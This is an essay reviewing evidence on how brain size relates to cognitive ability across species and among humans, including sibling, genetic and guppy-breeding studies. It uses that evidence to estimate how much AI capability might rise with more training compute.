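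As with chess ratings, the shape of the returns depends on the measure. The predictions in the table rise logarithmically with brain mass when expressed in percentage points, but as odds they rise roughly with its square root between 10 g and 400 g, which is much steeper in the long run. The data give no reason to prefer either description.

### Birds with small brains

The cylinder task produced one of the best-known challenges to the idea that species with bigger brains think better. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports that these three members of the crow family performed about as well as great apes. A jackdaw's brain weighs around 5 g and a chimpanzee's around 400 g. Taken at face value, the result suggests that having 80 times the brain mass gives chimpanzees little advantage on this task.

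That figure probably overrates the jackdaw. If both species score close to perfect, the test can't show how much better either could do. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports strong performance on the same task in an ordinary small songbird, which suggests the cylinder task is too easy to separate capable species. Also, because birds' neurons are so densely packed, the two species differ far less in neuron number than in brain mass.

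Birds' performance on harder tests doesn't follow their size either. When parrots had to wait for a better reward, African greys outperformed the macaws, some of which are much larger. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* considers feeding habits, metabolism, brain size and social life as explanations, but draws only very tentative conclusions.

Brain size still matters among birds. Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that absolute brain size predicted birds' performance on the cylinder task, even though they equalled primates with far larger brains. Performance seems to rise with brain size in both groups, but birds do better at a given brain size. Fitting a single line to both groups would therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of whatever makes bird brains so productive per gram.

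The effects of size and design could also be confused within primates. Bryer and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, describe how growth itself may change a brain's design. As a brain expands, its neurons move further apart, and the cortex may have to reorganise into more separate modules. On this account, absolute brain size predicts ability partly because it tracks this reorganisation, so the slope among primates would reflect both size and design.

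### Bees

The biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven challenged the link between brain size and thinking much more strongly in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009). A honeybee has about a million neurons, yet bees can learn abstract rules, such as choosing the option that matches a sample they have just seen. Chittka and Niven argued that tasks like counting may need very few neurons. They thought larger animals have larger brains partly because big bodies need bigger neurons and partly because their brains repeat the same circuits many times. In their view, this repetition gives larger animals sharper senses and more memory, but not necessarily new kinds of thought.

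Caspar and colleagues cite recent studies in which small-brained fish showed several abilities comparable to those of large-brained mammals, including primates.

This is good evidence that many tasks need only a tiny brain, but weaker evidence that extra neurons bring little. A pocket calculator can add as reliably as a large computer, but that doesn't show that the computer's other parts are useless. To estimate returns to scale by comparing bees with monkeys, researchers would need to measure, on the same terms for both, how many different problems each can solve, how fast it learns them and how well it transfers a solution to a new setting. No test battery covers that range. Sharper senses and more memory are also returns to scale, even if they don't amount to a new kind of thought.

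### Small-brained hominins

Two extinct members of the human lineage pose the same problem. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about 1.1 m tall and had a brain of roughly 400 cm³, the size of a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of about 450 to 600 cm³ and lived less than 350,000 years ago, when other hominins had brains twice as big.

Researchers aren't sure what these species could do. Stone tools lie in the same cave layers as the Flores bones, and most researchers think *H. floresiensis* made them. Early reports said the species also used fire, but later work tied the clearest traces of fire in the cave to modern humans. Claims about *H. naledi* are more contentious. In 2023, excavation leader Lee Berger and his colleagues announced that the species had buried its dead and carved marks on the walls of the cave where its bones were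 found. Expert reviewers judged the evidence for burial inadequate because the bones might have reached their positions without anyone digging a grave. The team has since published a longer defence.

If *H. floresiensis* made the tools, a chimpanzee-sized brain is enough for skilled stoneworking, and something other than size, such as brain design, hands or teaching, explains why wild chimpanzees don't do it. How much this reveals about returns to brain size depends on the species' ancestry. Some researchers think it descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large, and shrank on the island. In that case, its lineage kept making stone tools even though its brain shrank by half. Others trace it to an earlier, small-brained ancestor, in which case its brain shrank little. Either way, stone tools are evidence of only one mental ability, and a species could lose much of its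 planning, language or social skill and still make the same tools.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to cross-species testing is that a test may suit some bodies better than others. Raccoons, for example, have nimbler paws than cheetahs, and no cheetah opened the puzzle box. The carnivore researchers tried to allow for this by scoring each animal on 20 kinds of forelimb movement, and relative brain size still predicted success. They could not fully control for what each zoo animal had already learned about man-made objects.

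Deaner and colleagues reply more generally that differences in hunger, eyesight or grip can explain why one species outscores another on one test, but are less likely to explain why it does so across many unrelated tests. This argument works well for primates, which nearly all rely on vision and have capable hands, but less well for comparing a primate with a whale.

Another way around the problem is to count how often biologists report animals using tools, inventing new behaviour or learning from each other in the wild. These counts also correlate with brain size in mammals and birds, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*. Researchers have to correct the counts for how closely people have watched each species.

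Shared ancestry makes samples smaller than they look. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on tests, but they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. If so, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Recent studies use family trees to correct for this. The correction matters for the carnivores, because closely related species had very similar success rates.

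Susan Healy and Candy Rowe question whether researchers should use whole-brain size at all. Different regions have different functions, so two brains can weigh the same while one devotes most of its extra tissue to smell and the other to planning. In birds that store food, for example, spatial memory is linked to the size of the hippocampus, a region important for remembering places. In the primate memory test, however, van Schaik and colleagues found that no region clearly predicted scores better than the whole brain. This only partly answers the objection, because they had data on some regions for only a few species.

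The choice of data can also change the answer. *Whatever you want* argues that inconsistent results are the rule in research on primate brain evolution. Much depends on the test too, as studies of lemurs show. *The lemur baseline* (2020) compares lemurs with monkeys and apes on the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a standard set of tasks. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that mouse lemurs did as well on one primate test as monkeys with far larger brains. That fits poorly with the memory results, where brain size closely predicted scores.

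Logan and colleagues (2018) argue more broadly in *Beyond Brain Size* that the significance of differences in brain size is still unclear because researchers habitually use the minds of humans and other apes as the benchmark. A test built around what apes do well tends to favour animals that resemble apes.

### Is there a general ability to measure?

All of this assumes that a species has an overall cognitive ability that brain size could predict. If animals instead have a collection of separate skills, each with its own small circuit, there would be a different curve of returns for each skill, such as remembering hidden food or judging quantities.

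The primate evidence favours a general ability. Deaner and colleagues found that genera differed in overall performance but not in which tasks they did best, and that the memory scores correlated with brain size but not with diet, group size or nine other features of the animals' lives. But a general difference between species is distinct from g, the common factor that psychologists find among individual people. Great apes could outperform lemurs at everything even if an individual ape's score on one task didn't predict its score on the next. Van Schaik and colleagues accept that separate skills could also coexist with a general ability, and add that comparisons using whole-brain size are poorly suited to finding specialised skills if the general ability has a much larger effect.

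Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* discusses an AI Impacts survey in which people rated descriptions of animal behaviour without knowing the species. They judged birds to be about as intelligent as primates with similar numbers of neurons. The post concludes that if AI systems resemble animal brains, their abilities may scale "linearly-ish" with computing power. The survey does suggest that neuron number is a better guide than brain mass when comparing birds with primates. But it does not support linear returns in particular, because a ranking of animals by intelligence fits any curve that keeps rising, including a logarithmic one.

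The link between bigger brains and better test performance is fairly secure in monkeys and apes, plausible in birds, and supported by a single task in carnivores. The best available estimate is that scores rise 8 percentage points with each doubling of brain size, but it comes from a three-cup test on which an animal with a human-sized brain would score close to the maximum.

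## Brain size and ability within a single species

Members of one species have nearly the same brain regions, cell types and wiring plan, so comparing them comes closer to changing scale while keeping the design fixed than comparing different species does. They can also take the same test with the same kind of hands and eyes.

The drawback of comparing brains within a single species is that their sizes vary little. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports an average brain volume of 1,168 cm³ among adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with a standard deviation (SD) of 111 cm³, or 9.5%. Someone two SDs above the average has a brain about 1.5 times as large as someone two SDs below it. That is about half a doubling, whereas the step from a chimpanzee's neuron count to a human's is between one and two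 doublings.

### Correlations in people

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 samples with 26,764 people who had taken an intelligence test and had a brain scan. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.23 overall and 0.24 in healthy people, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. The correlation did not differ between children and adults or between men and women.

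Earlier estimates were higher. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) on healthy people, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 20 men. If the true correlation is 0.25, most samples of that size will give results between −0.2 and 0.6, and only those above 0.44 will be statistically significant. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the small studies that were published tended to overestimate the correlation. As samples grew, the correlations fell. Even in the 2022 data, the correlation in healthy samples averaged 0.25 in published papers and 0.21 in results the researchers obtained by writing to scientists.

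Choices of method also raised some estimates. A 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools other studies) gave 0.40 as its best estimate of the correlation. It favoured samples of people who had taken long, varied tests, and it adjusted correlations upwards for samples with an unusually narrow spread of scores, such as university students. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable combinations of such choices and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, with three-quarters no higher than 0.26.

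The researchers conclude that their figure is an upper limit, because selective publication has probably inflated it. That is a reasonable conclusion about the correlation between brain size and test scores, but less so about the correlation with ability, because poor tests add random error that hides part of any real relationship. In healthy samples, the correlation was 0.31 with the best tests and 0.19 with merely good ones. For 30 of the 454 results, the researchers entered a correlation of zero because the original paper reported only that the link was not significant, which pulls the average down a little.

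### UK Biobank

A single large preregistered study avoids selective publication. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, analysed 13,608 people over 40 from UK Biobank. They measured ability with a two-minute test of 13 reasoning questions. After they adjusted for sex, age, height and ancestry, the correlation between score and brain volume was 0.19. An extra 100 cm³ of brain volume was associated with a score 0.14 SD higher, or about two points on an IQ scale.

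The test measured ability imprecisely. When people took it twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, although their ability had presumably changed little. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation between brain size and test score by the square root of the test's reliability. Dividing 0.19 by √0.60 gives about 0.25, close to the figure from the pooled studies.

Cox and colleagues had better tests for many participants in the same project. They combined four tests, covering reasoning, processing speed and the ability to switch between tasks, to estimate general cognitive ability (*g*). Brain volume correlated with *g* at 0.276 (uncertainty range 0.252 to 0.300). They adjusted for age and sex but not for height, which may explain a little of the difference from Nave's result.

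Most participants in both studies were middle-aged or older, so ageing could explain part of the correlation by both shrinking the brain and lowering scores. In Cox and colleagues' study, several measures of the brain's size and condition together explained 13.6% of the variation in *g* among older people, but only 5.4% among the middle-aged. Ageing can't be the main source of the correlation with size, though, because it also appears in children.

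Nave and colleagues also noticed that the relationship between brain size and ability seemed weaker, or absent, among people with very small or very large brains. A flattening among the largest brains would be the most direct sign of diminishing returns in these data, but few people have brains that large, and diminishing returns would not explain the apparent weakening among the smallest.

### What a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 means

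Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% and one of 0.3 to 9%.

| Estimate | People | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy samples | 23,403 | 0.24 | 6% |
| The same, adjusted for narrow spreads of scores | 9,057 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Nave and colleagues, two-minute test | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |
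| The same, adjusted for test error | 13,608 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Cox and colleagues, four tests combined | 18,426 | 0.28 | 8% |

Nave and colleagues give a figure of about 2% because they count only what brain volume adds beyond sex and height, which predict much of a person's brain volume.

On any of these estimates, brain size is a poor guide to an individual's ability. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 56 to 60% of the time. Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons alone is unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

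That conclusion is about differences between people and does not show that returns to scale are low. The share of variation in ability that brain volume explains depends on how much brain size varies, as well as on how much ability each extra cubic centimetre adds. If the correlation is 0.25, brain volume explains about 6% of the variation. If human brains varied twice as much in size and each cubic centimetre still added the same amount, it would explain about 21%. Returns to scale depend on the gain per cubic centimetre, and whether that gain stays the same in brains much larger than any human's is a separate question.

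### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

Nutrition and health could produce the correlation even if brain size had no effect. A child who eats well and avoids serious illness may grow a larger brain and also learn more at school. Nave and colleagues tried to remove such influences statistically. Adjusting for height, which partly reflects childhood nutrition, lowered the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.19. Adjusting for birthplace and a measure of neighbourhood poverty instead of ancestry left it at 0.19. They could not adjust for influences that were not recorded.

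Comparing siblings is a stronger test, because siblings share parents and usually a home and a diet. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, tested whether siblings with larger brains tend to score higher. Earlier studies, each with fewer than 100 people, had found no such tendency. In a sample of 1,022 people, the correlation within families was 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698, using head circumference in place of brain volume, it was 0.19. Compared with the 0.25 to 0.28 found in UK Biobank after similar corrections, a correlation of 0.18 means that roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the association remains within families.

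The sibling comparison also rules out the possibility that brain size and intelligence are linked only because intelligent people tend to have children with large-brained people. Such pairings would leave some families with many genetic variants for both traits, even if neither trait affected the other. But each child inherits a random draw of its parents' variants, as Lee and Morris (2025) explain in a review of genetic research on intelligence. A child who inherits more of the variants for a large brain is therefore no more likely to inherit the unrelated ones for high scores. Other differences between siblings, such as an illness that only one of them had, could still explain the link.

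### Genetic tests

To see whether the same genetic variants are linked to both brain size and intelligence, geneticists scan the DNA of many thousands of people at millions of points where people differ. They look for variants that go with larger brains and variants that go with higher intelligence scores. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) used data from 47,316 people for brain volume and 269,867 for intelligence. The genetic correlation, which measures how closely the variants' effects on the two traits line up, was 0.24. *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide association data* (2023) estimates it at 0.21, with a range from 0.13 to 0.29.

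Genetic overlap alone doesn't show which trait affects the other, but its pattern can suggest an answer. If a larger brain raises ability, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence scores, though other variants could raise scores without enlarging the brain, for example by improving synapses. Jansen and colleagues found roughly this pattern. All 24 variants most clearly linked to brain volume shifted intelligence in the same direction as volume, while only 151 of the 243 variants most clearly linked to intelligence (62%) shifted both traits in the same direction. Lee and Morris regard the effect of brain size on intelligence as "probably causal", but warn that the pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants for brain size.

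Mendelian randomisation uses these data to estimate the effect of brain size on ability. Suppose a variant adds 0.02 SD to brain volume and 0.003 SD to test scores. If it affects scores only by enlarging the brain, then one SD of brain volume raises ability by 0.15 SD. Jansen and colleagues' estimate, averaged over many variants, is also 0.15 SD. Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, estimate 0.22 SD for the volume inside the skull, with a range from 0.11 to 0.33. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that infant head size affects intelligence but found no effect of birth weight or length, which counts against the idea that brain size merely reflects general healthy growth.

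Both teams also found an effect in the opposite direction, from ability to brain size. Jansen and colleagues estimated it at 0.14, and Korologou-Linden and colleagues at 0.40 in children, larger than the effect of brain size on ability. Much of this reverse effect may be an artefact, although learning does change the brain to some extent. In the British data, the genetic variants used as proxies for ability explained more of the variation in brain size than in ability, so they may well act on the brain first. When the researchers removed the variants that showed this pattern most strongly, the apparent effects on brain size shrank.

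The method's weak point is its assumption that genetic variants for brain size affect ability only through size. The genes that Jansen and colleagues link to both traits mostly help to regulate cell growth. Such a gene might change how neurons branch and connect as well as how large the brain becomes. The estimated effect of size would then wrongly include any benefit from those neural changes.

Still, the sibling and genetic estimates are fairly close. An extra SD of brain volume seems to bring roughly 0.15 to 0.22 SD of ability. The reason is less clear. Lee and Morris suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain critical regions, which nobody can count in a living person. In Nave and colleagues' data, grey matter had the strongest link with scores (0.13), followed by white matter (0.06), which consists largely of the fibres between regions.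 But the link was almost as strong for the fluid in and around the brain (0.05), which does no computation. The amount of fluid may reflect how large the brain was before it shrank with age.

Researchers have not found a single critical region either. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (2025) measures the associations between *g* and the local shape and size of the cortex in 38,379 people. These associations range from −0.12 to 0.17, so no single spot predicts ability as well as total brain volume does.

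### Men and women

Men's brains are on average about 1.41 SD larger than women's, yet Cox and colleagues note that the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. If the relationship between brain volume and IQ found within each sex also held between the sexes, men would average about four to six IQ points more than women.

Adjusting for height barely changes the correlation between brain size and ability in UK Biobank, which counts against the idea that body size is the explanation because a larger body might need more brain to run it. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of women's brains, such as a thicker cortex, make up for the smaller volume. It is uncertain whether women's cortex is thicker, though, as Goriounova and Mansvelder (2019), in *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, describe men's as thicker.

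The link between brain size and test scores is about equally strong within each sex, so the absence of a gap in average scores between men and women doesn't show that the link is spurious. But it does show that two groups within a species can differ in average brain volume by more than one SD without differing in average ability. The slope describes variation in brain size among men or among women. Extra volume that arises in some other way may add more ability, less or none.

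### Dog breeds

Dogs are a single species, but their brains vary in size far more than people's do. In *Absolute brain size predicts dog breed differences in executive function* (2019), Daniel Horschler and colleagues used results from more than 7,000 purebred dogs of 74 breeds, whose owners had tested them at home by following instructions from a website. In a memory test, the owner hid a treat under one of two cups and made the dog wait before choosing. In a test of self-control, the owner told the dog not to take a treat, then watched, looked away or covered their own eyes.

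Breeds with larger brains did better on both tests, even after the researchers allowed for how closely related the breeds are. Results on other tests, such as reasoning, varied widely. So the study supports returns to brain size in some abilities and extends the result on memory beyond primates.

The comparison of dog breeds is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. The brain weights were estimates for each breed, and large breeds have large brains, so brain size is hard to separate from body size. Breeders have also selected dogs for temperament and trainability for generations, so a retriever may leave a treat alone for longer than a terrier for reasons unrelated to brain size.

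### Breeding guppies for larger brains

All of the evidence so far comes from differences that already existed, but Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues created a difference by breeding guppies (small tropical fish) for brain size. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes the procedure. The researchers started with three groups of 75 pairs and let each pair breed before weighing the parents' brains, because weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish. They compared each brain's weight with that expected for a fish of that length, then ranked the pairs. Offspring of the top quarter founded a large-brained line, and those of the bottom quarter a small-brained one.

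Brain size responded quickly to selection. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations, the lines differed in brain size by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, the gap was 15.4% and the large-brained fish also had 11.9% more neurons.

The larger brains seemed to help with learning. In the first test, large-brained females were better than small-brained ones at telling two symbols from four to find food. Male guppies are hard to motivate with food, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues put a female at the end of a maze (*A larger brain confers a benefit*, 2014). Large-brained males learned the route faster than small-brained ones.

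The large-brained lines also had disadvantages. In the original experiment, their guts were smaller, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and their first broods were 19% smaller. Large-brained females also grew more slowly when young, and they did not make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better. However, *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that large-brained males had more developed sexual traits, which may help them attract mates.

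Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who had also questioned the use of whole-brain size in comparisons between species, doubted that the first test showed a cognitive benefit. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) later found, in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, that the large-brained lines also have a more "proactive" personality. This could offer another explanation for the result, because a bolder fish might explore a maze sooner and find the exit first without being any better at learning.

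A harder test, serial reversal learning, gave a mixed result. An animal learns which of two options brings food, and researchers then repeatedly switch which one does. Some animals eventually learn the pattern and change their choice almost immediately after each switch. Among 96 females from the seventh generation, those with larger brains learned and remembered better, but they were no more likely to adopt this strategy. This fits Chittka and Niven's idea that extra neurons bring more of the same abilities before they bring new ones, although a 15% difference in brain size may be too small to produce a new strategy.

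The experiment provides limited evidence about returns to brain size. It compares lines bred for larger brains with lines bred for smaller ones, so the gap in learning could come from damage to the small-brained fish as easily as from a gain in the large-brained ones. There were also only three lines of each kind. Any other gene that happened to become common in a line would affect all of its fish, so testing hundreds of fish doesn't amount to hundreds of independent trials.

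Whether a larger brain improves a guppy's fitness depends on where the fish lives. In 2015 the same group released 4,800 guppies into artificial streams with a predatory fish. Large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones, while brain size made no clear difference to males. In a safe laboratory tank, the smaller broods of large-brained females are the more visible effect. The same increase in brain size could therefore raise fitness in one place and lower it in another, even if the extra neurons have the same effect on learning in both.

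## Turning brain-size correlations into a rate of return

Even a correlation as weak as 0.24 between brain volume and ability can matter for AI. People's brains differ so little in size that extrapolating this correlation to a brain twice or ten times as big implies large returns.

### The calculation

Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ in healthy people. Someone whose brain is one SD larger than average therefore scores 0.24 SD higher on average, or 3.6 IQ points. One SD of brain volume is about 10% of the average volume, so if returns are logarithmic, every further 10% adds another 0.24 SD.

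Doubling a brain's size takes 7.3 of these 10% steps, because 1.1^7.3 = 2. A doubling therefore adds 7.3 × 0.24 = 1.7 SD of ability, about 26 IQ points. A tenfold increase takes 24.2 steps and adds 5.8 SD.

Forecasters usually want to know the gain from more compute rather than more size. The compute needed to train an AI model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training data, and developers tend to increase the two in proportion. Compute then grows as the square of size, so ten times the compute allows a model only 3.2 times as large. On that basis, the gain is about 2.9 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

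The result rests on several assumptions:

- The whole correlation exists because larger brains make people more able.
- Brain volume is a fair measure of computing material.
- Ability keeps rising with the logarithm of size, far beyond any human brain.
- An SD of ability means the same amount at every level.
- Brain volume corresponds to an AI model's parameters, and data grows in step with them.

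Correcting the first assumption lowers the figures somewhat. The sibling and genetic studies suggest that an extra SD of brain volume brings 0.15 to 0.22 SD of ability. That gives 1.1 to 1.6 SD per doubling of brain volume and 1.8 to 2.7 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

The spread of brain sizes matters just as much. *Mean Intracranial Volume of Brain among Patients with Normal Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports a spread of 11% among 285 patients, while *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports about 8% within each sex in UK Biobank data. A narrower spread gives a higher rate, because the same gain in ability comes from a smaller increase in size. With a spread of 8%, doubling brain size adds 2.2 SD of ability instead of 1.7. The within-sex spread is the right one for a correlation adjusted for sex.

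### Choosing a curve

The estimated rate of return depends mostly on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Each curve in the table gives a gain of 0.24 SD for the first 10% of extra volume, so they all fit the correlation equally well.

| Kind of return | 10% larger | Twice as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.24 SD | 2.4 SD | 21.6 SD |
| Square root | 0.24 SD | 2.0 SD | 10.6 SD |
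| Logarithmic | 0.24 SD | 1.7 SD | 5.8 SD |
| Saturating | 0.24 SD | 1.3 SD | 2.4 SD |

For someone with a brain 20% larger than average, which is two SDs, the linear and saturating curves differ by 0.04 SD, or about half an IQ point. No existing study could detect that difference. At ten times the average size, the curves differ by 19 SD. Data on people can therefore give the slope at human brain size, but the estimate for a tenfold increase depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

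Chimpanzees provide a rough check on the logarithmic rate. Their brains are a little under a third the size of human brains, so the rate puts them about 3 SD below the human average. Most people who score that low can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can. The rate seems to understate the gap, either because returns are steeper over that range or because the two species differ in more than brain size.

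The slope among people might also understate what a whole species would gain from larger brains. Evolution has adjusted the parts of the brain to work together at the usual size, so a person with an unusually large brain has extra tissue in a design suited to a smaller one. A species that stayed at the larger size for long enough could adapt to it. But the mismatch is probably slight for people within two SDs of the average, and most of the data come from them.

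### Does volume measure computing material?

In mice, brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, counted the cells in the brains of 19 male mice born in the same week. The heaviest brain weighed 1.33 times as much as the lightest, while the number of neurons varied 1.63-fold. Mass and neuron number were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.41 in the cortex. Mice with more cortical neurons tended to have smaller ones.

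If the same is true of people, returns to neurons could be larger than returns to volume. Suppose that volume predicts ability only because it tracks neuron number, and that volume and neuron number correlate at 0.41. The correlation between neuron number and ability would then be 0.24 ÷ 0.41, or 0.59. If neuron number varied by 17% per SD, doubling it would add about 2.6 SD to ability. This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted neurons in people who have also taken intelligence tests. Errors in the mouse counts would also make the correlation between volume and neuron number look weaker than it is.

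Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, however, showed in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (2019) that neuron numbers rose nearly in step with brain size in guppies bred for larger brains. Inherited differences in brain size may therefore involve neuron number more than other differences in brain size do. If so, volume is a better proxy for neuron number in the genetic studies than the mouse data suggest.

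### Comparing brains with AI models

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a June 2025 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares the rate of return estimated from brains with one estimated from AI. Effective compute is the raw training compute that older algorithms would need to reach the same performance. The essay estimates that a tenfold increase could allow three times as many copies of an AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able.

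The SDs refer to the spread of ability within a profession. In a profession with two million members, someone 3 SD above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone 5 SD above is roughly the best. The best person across 500 such professions would be about 6 SD above. Redwood Research thinks natural human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SD. It still prefers SDs to rankings, because the best Go programs would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths, and a ranking can't sensibly express that.

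The estimate of 1.2 SD comes mostly from exams that people also take. OpenAI's GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 SD higher on the SAT, 1.2 SD higher on the law school entrance test and 1.9 SD higher on a calculus exam. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about 1 SD in programming and mathematics contests. The essay's guess is that each step took about ten times as much of the relevant training.

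The brain data give a higher rate. A footnote in the essay takes an SD of brain volume as 12% and the correlation with IQ as 0.3. A tenfold larger brain is then 20 SDs larger, which would add 6 SD of IQ. The footnote then considers several adjustments:

- If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to a tenfold larger model with ten times the data, the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls to 3 SD.
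- Larger brains may have more synapses per unit of volume, so that a 12% larger brain has 19% more of them. The footnote puts the gain at 5 SD in this case, but its own figures give 4.
- A tenfold larger brain also uses ten times as much computation whenever it thinks. Ten times the training compute makes an AI only about three times as costly to run, so the brain figure gives AI too much credit.
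- Ageing and harmful mutations may both shrink the brain and impair it in other ways, which would inflate the correlation.
- A larger brain gets no extra experience, whereas an AI developer can add data along with parameters. This is a reason to expect more from AI than from brains.

The essay estimates a gain of 2 to 6 SD per tenfold increase in compute from the brain data, but gives this estimate less weight than the record of AI models. Six tenfold increases would add about 7 SD at the lower rate drawn from AI models and 36 SD at the top of the brain range.

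It makes sense to give the AI record more weight, because it covers tenfold increases that developers have made, while the brain data cover differences of 10 or 20%. The gap between the two estimates may be wider than it looks, because people who sit law school or graduate entrance tests are a select group and probably vary less than the general population. A gain of 1 SD among them is therefore likely to be less than 1 SD on an IQ scale.

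Some evidence points to faster gains in AI. During one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero gained about 1.9 SD on the human scale from less than a threefold increase in compute, which suggests nearly 4 SD per tenfold increase. But comparing two points in the same run can overstate the rate of progress, and a larger version of the program seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. Redwood Research expects the returns to AI to move closer to those of brains as models become superhuman, though the brain data don't extend beyond the human range.

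*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast, also bases its rate on AI rather than brains. It uses how fast earlier AI systems moved through the human range on various measures to estimate how quickly AI systems get better at choosing research directions.

### A sixfold range from the median to genius?

The same data can also give an estimate of how much extra scale would separate an average person from a genius. In the LessWrong forum post *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tickybob (2025) gives a toy estimate of sixfold.

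The post takes the number of cortical neurons to vary by 17% per SD and to explain 5% of the variation in intelligence, a correlation of 0.224. If neuron number explained all the variation, its spread would have to be 1 ÷ 0.224, or 4.47, times wider to produce the same differences in intelligence. That gives an SD of 76% in what the post calls "effective neuron count". The most intelligent of 10 billion people should be about 6.5 SD above average, with 1 + 6.5 × 0.76, or about six, times the average effective count. If compute grows as the square of size, an AI would need only 36 times the compute to cover the same range of human intelligence.

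This calculation assumes that ability rises linearly with the number of neurons. That assumption fails at the low end of the scale, because it implies that anyone more than 1.3 SD below average, about 9% of people, has a negative number of effective neurons.

A logarithmic reading avoids this but gives a very different answer. A sixfold increase amounts to 11.4 steps of 17%, and each adds 0.224 SD, for a total of about 2.5 SD. Roughly one person in 200 is that far above average. Reaching 6.5 SD would take about 96 times the average number of neurons, and around 9,000 times the compute instead of 36. According to the post, its conclusion hardly depends on whether neurons explain 5% or 15% of the variation, but on the logarithmic reading, going from 5% to 15% lowers the required increase in neurons from 96-fold to 14-fold.

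The replies to the post discuss whether the ingredients of intelligence add together or multiply, in which case one very poor ingredient can spoil the rest. Ability should follow a bell curve if they add, and have a long upper tail if they multiply. tickybob took the bell curve of IQ scores as evidence for adding. But as one reply noted, test publishers adjust the scores to fit a bell curve, so the shape of the scores doesn't show which view is right.

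### Why people with similar brains differ so much

Scaling laws for AI models seem hard to reconcile with how much people vary. These laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and training data. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses a well-known one from 2022:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that no model can avoid. Making a model 10% larger shrinks the middle term by 3%, and doubling it shrinks that term by 21%. If brains followed a similar law, people whose brains differ in size by 10% should be almost equally capable, yet some people make discoveries in physics while others struggle with simple puzzles.

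Separating size from other factors resolves much of the conflict. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ability, and an extra 10% in volume brings fewer than four IQ points. The large differences between people aren't evidence of large returns to scale, because they mostly come from something other than size.

A small improvement in loss could still make a large difference to what a mind can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, while someone at 99.9% will finish 90%. People could therefore differ only slightly in loss but greatly in how many tasks they finish. But we don't know how loss relates to IQ, so this possibility doesn't give us a rate of return either.

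Harmful mutations are another candidate. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Fixing a slow car with a broken fuel tank takes an afternoon, much less time than building the first car from scratch, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car is already in it. Likewise, the most able people may have fewer harmful mutations in a design that everyone shares, rather than a better design.

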